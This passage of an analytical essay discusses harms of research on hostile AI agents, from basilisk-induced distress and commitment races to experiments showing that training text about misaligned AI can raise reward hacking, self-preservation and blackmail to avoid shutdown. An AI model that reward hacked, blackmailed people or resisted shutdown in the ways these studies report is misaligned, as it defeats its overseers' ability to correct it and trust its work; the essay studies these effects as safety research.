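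Bostrom's definition includes only true information, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover an argument that fails. But the argument has still caused distress. Raemon writes that about once a month LessWrong's moderators see a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. Explaining why the threat fails seldom reassures these people, who think of another special case and start worrying again. He recommends sleep, exercise, company and in some cases a therapist. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. He also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously without being frightened by it.

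This harm seems to depend on how a writer presents the idea and who reads it. A writer can reduce the harm by explaining why the threat fails and leaving out vivid descriptions of torture. Yudkowsky's comment in capital letters probably increased the harm.

### The case for the research

People may have only one chance to influence how advanced AI systems bargain. An angry person who swears revenge usually calms down, but *The Commitment Races problem* points out that an AI system could make a vow permanent by changing its own code. It may also have a reason to do so early, before it is wise enough to choose well. If it bound itself to a foolish demand, becoming more intelligent later would not help. If researchers find such mistakes in advance, developers can try to prevent them.

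Kokotajlo argues that even if threats and damaging fights are rare among people today, they may not be rare among AI systems. An AI system could make more devastating threats, and others may find it harder to retaliate. It may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit its weakness. And people do fight and threaten each other where no one keeps order.

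*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, observes that the ability to make binding commitments could either help AI systems cooperate or lock them into incompatible demands. The outcome may depend on which commitments developers allow or encourage. Many of the remedies require publicity. For example, a provision to renegotiate incompatible demands helps only if both sides know about it, so keeping the research secret would remove much of its benefit.

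The research can also help people decide which futures to work towards. Buhler (2023), in the series of posts *What values will control the Future?*, asks what powerful civilizations will value and what this implies for people trying to improve the long-term future. Suppose our civilization's use of its part of space would be worth 1, and that if we died out, there would be an even chance of another civilization taking our place. If the other civilization's use of that space is worth 0.9, our extinction loses 0.55 in expectation. If it is worth 0, the loss is 1, and if it is worth −1, the loss is 1.5. Someone choosing between preventing extinction and improving our descendants' values therefore has a reason to ask what other civilizations would want.

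Imagining other agents can also help people see their own values as one set among many. In the True Prisoner's Dilemma, two paperclips seem trivial to a human next to a billion lives, but the machine places no value on the lives. Someone who expects a rival to recognise the importance of human life will propose agreements that the rival has no reason to accept. Critch suggests asking which norms very different civilizations could all support, and thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something similar. People can recognise that others want different things without caring less about human lives.

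Critch's suggestion may be too hopeful about what powerful agents would agree to. An objection in *Acausal normalcy* is that an agent becomes less interested in cooperating as it becomes more powerful. It may be unsure of its relative power, and others may punish it for breaking norms even to their own detriment, but there is no reason why these considerations should exactly cancel out its advantage. The norms such agents shared might then favour the more powerful ones.

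### Whether the models are too loose to inform anyone

A sceptic can object that people can invent an agent to support any conclusion. We can imagine one superintelligence that gives people a reason to donate money and another that gives them a reason to keep it, and we have no observations that show which is more likely to exist. If both have a probability of roughly one in a trillion, a tiny error in either estimate can reverse the advice.

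The objection is particularly serious for acausal reasoning. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* discusses whether we should cooperate with distant agents who reason as we do. A comment in it argues that people who are deeply uncertain what to do if their choices have acausal influence should probably remain just as uncertain overall. Kokotajlo introduces his argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that it had stood the test of time.

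This objection applies less to much of the theory, because the theory's conclusions are conditional. If two agents bind themselves to demands that add up to more than the whole, they cannot both get what they want, whatever they want it for. A designer can learn from this what to avoid, even without knowing how often it will happen. Researchers can also measure some of the quantities that the models require. They can estimate q by testing how often an AI system gives in to threats, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with language models, but they have no similar way to find out what a civilization in another galaxy wants.

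If these models are too vague to help anyone prevent a conflict, as the sceptic objects, they are probably also too vague to help malicious people start one. The research could still do harm, however, because even an unsound argument can frighten people.

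## Whether writing about misaligned agents makes AI systems misaligned

AI systems learn from research on hostile agents too. In a stage called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict how passages of text continue, using an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. If a passage introduces an AI system that is about to be shut down, a good prediction depends on what AI systems in such passages usually do. Developers later turn the same model into an AI assistant, so its predictions about how an AI would act may affect how it acts.

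Self-fulfilling misalignment occurs when an AI model behaves badly because its training text described AI systems behaving badly. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, drew attention to the possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He argued that training a capable model on essays predicting that such models will have bad goals makes it more likely to have them. He wanted researchers to measure the effect, and developers to act quickly if it proved real. He has called it "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

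One of Turner's examples was a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. A method for tracing outputs to training text linked the statement most strongly to a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a commenter noticed that the second-strongest link was to a story about a man dying of thirst who cannot crawl away from a snake. So a model can learn about self-preservation from text that never mentions AI.

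### Documents about reward hacking

An AI system reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code. Shortly before Turner's post, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it reward hack more. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated two sets of documents. One set, of about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), described a Claude that often reward hacks. The other, of about 92 million tokens, described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour it described.

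The researchers trained existing models further on one set of documents or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to reward hack. The largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second. One of the other models did not reward hack more after training on the first set.

Hu and colleagues then applied post-training, which uses example conversations and rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Realistic versions removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite tests, already rare, fell to about zero, and milder reward hacking remained only slightly elevated. But after one kind of post-training, 1.5% of responses still showed deceptive reasoning, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

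Post-training may also hide an effect without removing it. In another experiment, the researchers took models that rarely sought reward after post-training and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them reward hacked more, but the models that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude sought reward much more often than the others.

### Changing what a model learns about AI from the start

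In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI that language models saw from the beginning of training. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

They measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions. The misaligned action would be useful for many different goals, for example because it gains resources or avoids a shutdown. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. A model's score is how often it picks the misaligned action,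 averaged over eight ways of presenting the question.

For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AI systems in similar situations. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The researchers added either the good examples or the bad ones to the training text, where they made up about 1% of it. They generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect would extend beyond the situations in the documents.

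| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to questions they did not cover. The evidence that text about misaligned AI does harm is weaker. Adding more such text raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points, to 51%, on the questions it covered and did not raise it on the others. Choosing at random would give 50%, so even then the model showed hardly any preference for misaligned actions.

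Removing text had a larger effect than adding documents about misaligned AI, but the filter removed about 46 billion tokens from the pretraining text, while the added documents came to about 5 billion. The filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not, along with text about other hostile non-human characters. So we can't tell from the 14-point improvement how much harm comes from essays on hostile AI alone. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model in each condition, because each took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. Nobody knows how much two models trained on the same text would differ.

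All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. However, those documents did leave a lasting increase in misalignment in some versions of the experiment where the researchers added them only late in training.

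The post-training examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking, so targeting deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap. But a LessWrong summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that after further harmless training, models drifted back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training.

### Whether the effect reaches realistic tasks

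In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment with a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

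On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. The order did not hold on tests less like the documents. Only two of seven chat tests showed a difference between the versions trained on good and bad documents. The version trained on good documents was less likely to blackmail someone, but the version trained on bad documents showed more concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without the documents. The versions did not differ significantly on average when they had to carry out tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat at impossible coding problems.

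OpenAI hypothesises that both kinds of documents may make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. If so, text about misaligned AI could be mildly useful. But 340 million tokens, added after pretraining, may have been too few or too late to show an effect.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a more positive result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The researchers think the models had too little guidance for such situations and fell back on expectations learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved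 worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

Kutasov and colleagues generated stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Training a model on them cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment with constitution documents, the improvement lasted through further training with rewards.

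Anthropic has said that the main cause of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The experiments do not establish this, because nobody retrained the model without the science fiction. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if such text didn't cause it. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas also worked, cutting the average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

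The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents had a clear advantage over its bad ones. Anthropic's documents described the character of the assistant it was training and explained why that assistant behaves as it does, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems. OpenAI's result is still hard to reconcile with the theory that models fall back on pretraining when safety training gives them no guidance. Its models had no safety training, yet the documents made no consistent difference to how the models carried out tasks.

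Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training overrides what a model learned from documents. In their invented world, AI clerks choose crews for trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens that included documents about clerks who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

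The effect of documents about clerks who maximize profit was also easy to weaken. After a similar number of contrary examples, the model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. This suggests that a few post-training examples could override a model's expectations, whether good or bad. The documents had the most effect when the later examples didn't make the motive clear. However, these experiments did not involve hostile AI, and most used only one training run per condition.

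### How much one more essay could matter

Critics of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about losing control of AI, have complained that such writing may cause what it warns against. The AI Futures Project replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and little like the Terminator. The AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter even more as companies use more of their computing power training models on hard problems. It argues that self-fulfilling misalignment needs very prominent documents and little or no later training against it, as in the reward-hacking experiment.

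Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens in all and got only a six-point increase, which supports the point about prominence. An essay of 7,500 words is about 10,000 tokens, so matching that total would take around 550,000 essays. If the proportion of the training text matters instead, matching it for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 10 million essays. Tice and colleagues also covered each situation in thousands of similar documents, which a single author's essays would not do.

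The claim that post-training removes the effect is only partly right. The effect of bad documents mostly faded in the reward-hacking experiment, and such documents did no lasting harm in Tice and colleagues' main comparison. But after post-training, a 25-point gap remained between their ordinary model and the one trained on good documents. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post also objects that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail the same way.

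A small amount of text may have a larger effect if it describes a particular model. A commenter on Turner's post quotes Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which says that an early version sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in an Anthropic paper on deceptive AI. For instance, it mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken company supposedly involved in its training. This shows that research can affect a later model's behaviour, although the quoted passage describes false statements rather than hostile acts.

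*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger worries the problem may become far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AI, because existing text about such systems is much more negative. The experiments above cannot rule this out, since none of the models they tested was superhuman.

### Silence, filtering, labels and better examples

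The most drastic response is for people to write less about misaligned AI. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports sharing most ideas openly but draws on the reward-hacking experiment to recommend limiting public discussion of threats that are especially novel, non-obvious or catastrophic. Publicizing some of these threats could cause harm even if no AI system read about them.

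If researchers stopped writing about misaligned agents, they would lose criticism of their ideas, and developers would find it harder to learn what to prevent. Stopping would also achieve little, because older stories would remain in the training text. Kokotajlo asked Turner to make clear that people were not wrong to produce such text, and wrote, "The point to intervene is in the AIs, not in the human discourse." Turner first called this an empirical question, but then added a note saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and that self-censorship would be too small to make a difference.

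Another commenter, Martin Randall, could hardly think of a case in which the writing would have been a mistake. He argued that if training on ordinary text is dangerous, people have to discuss misaligned AI to discover this. He thought the writing would be a mistake only if ordinary text were safe apart from the parts about misaligned AI, and that a single famous film would already have made such text unsafe. His claim about the film is too strong, because the danger may depend on how much text about misaligned AI there is.

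Developers can instead filter their training data, which lets people go on writing. Filtering lowered the average performance of Tice and colleagues' model on general tests by only about one percentage point. But their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and a model with little knowledge of AI safety would be less useful to safety researchers. The LessWrong moderator Raemon wants to use slightly superhuman AI to align much stronger systems, which he thinks requires knowledge of how alignment can fail. Turner replies that he wants to avoid training models on the claim that AI deceives, not to keep them from learning about deception.

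Filtering could also make later mistakes worse. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* argues that most information about whether an AI's action is good or bad comes from the text that a broad filter would remove. A model that had never read about reward hacking might try it less often, but if it still discovered the behaviour during training, it might become more misaligned because it would lack the context to correct itself. A narrower filter would avoid much of this problem. Tice and colleagues suggest, for example, that it may be worth removing detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

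Researchers could make such filtering easier by putting a recognisable label on documents they want excluded. Website owners can also ask developers not to collect their pages for training, or limit how fast programs can download them. Neither measure burdens researchers much, because people can still read the work. But both depend on developers' cooperation, and quotations or summaries of a document may omit its label. Labelled research would also be missing from the training data of models that researchers use to search and discuss the literature.

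A label could instead change what the model learns from a document. One commenter on Turner's post suggested inserting notes in which a good AI says it hopes the events described never happen. This may not work well, because models can fail to learn negations in their training documents, as found in a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues cited by Baines and colleagues. Turner's proposals include giving the AI a special token that stands for its own, well-behaved character. Another commenter worried that a user who found a way to reverse this character would get every kind of bad behaviour at once.

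Adding text about well-behaved AI to training data has the best experimental support, and it doesn't require anyone to stop writing or reading anything. *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, a LessWrong post, recommends that developers generate millions of such stories and conversations. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding such text reduced average performance on general tests by two to four percentage points. Adding a tenth as many documents, only in the last 1% of the training before post-training, was almost as effective as adding them throughout. The main risk for research is misplaced confidence in models that appear well-behaved. A model might score well because it has learned to recognise tests, or it might praise the rules in conversation and then ignore them, as the model in the trading experiment did.

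### Whether this applies to abstract game theory

Nearly all these experiments used documents about how AI systems behave. Stories about a paperclip maximizer are such documents, but Fearon's model of war and Alger and Weibull's theorems are not. The proposed mechanism gives less reason to worry about game theory of this kind, because a model does not learn what an AI assistant will do from a paper on two states dividing a territory. A filter aimed at discussion of AI would also leave most such papers in the training data, so the improvement in Tice and colleagues' filtered model is no evidence that game theory does harm.

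Text about game theory could still have an indirect effect by making a model more likely to reason about payoffs. Even the documents about a Claude that never reward hacks increased how often the largest model reasoned about reward, from 0.5% to 2.2% of responses, but the model reward hacked less often. Hu and colleagues think the reasoning increased because some of the documents contained the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. A commenter on Turner's post gave a 10–60% probability that language models' apparently consistent preferences are a self-fulfilling result of text about utility functions. He added that this would take more inferential steps than learning to reward hack from documents about reward hacking.

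Abstract descriptions also seem to influence models less than examples do. In the trading experiment, documents about the charter raised one model's compliance from 19% to 53% on two rules that its later examples never demonstrated. The gain was smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that demonstrated these rules. A theorem about threats may therefore influence models less than a story in which an AI carries out a threat.

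Researchers could test this by writing the same game theory in two versions, one about firms and one about AI systems. They could train one model on each version and a third on unrelated text, then compare how often the three make threats or reject fair offers. If only the version about AI systems changed a model's behaviour, theorists could avoid most of the risk by calling their players A and B instead of AI systems.
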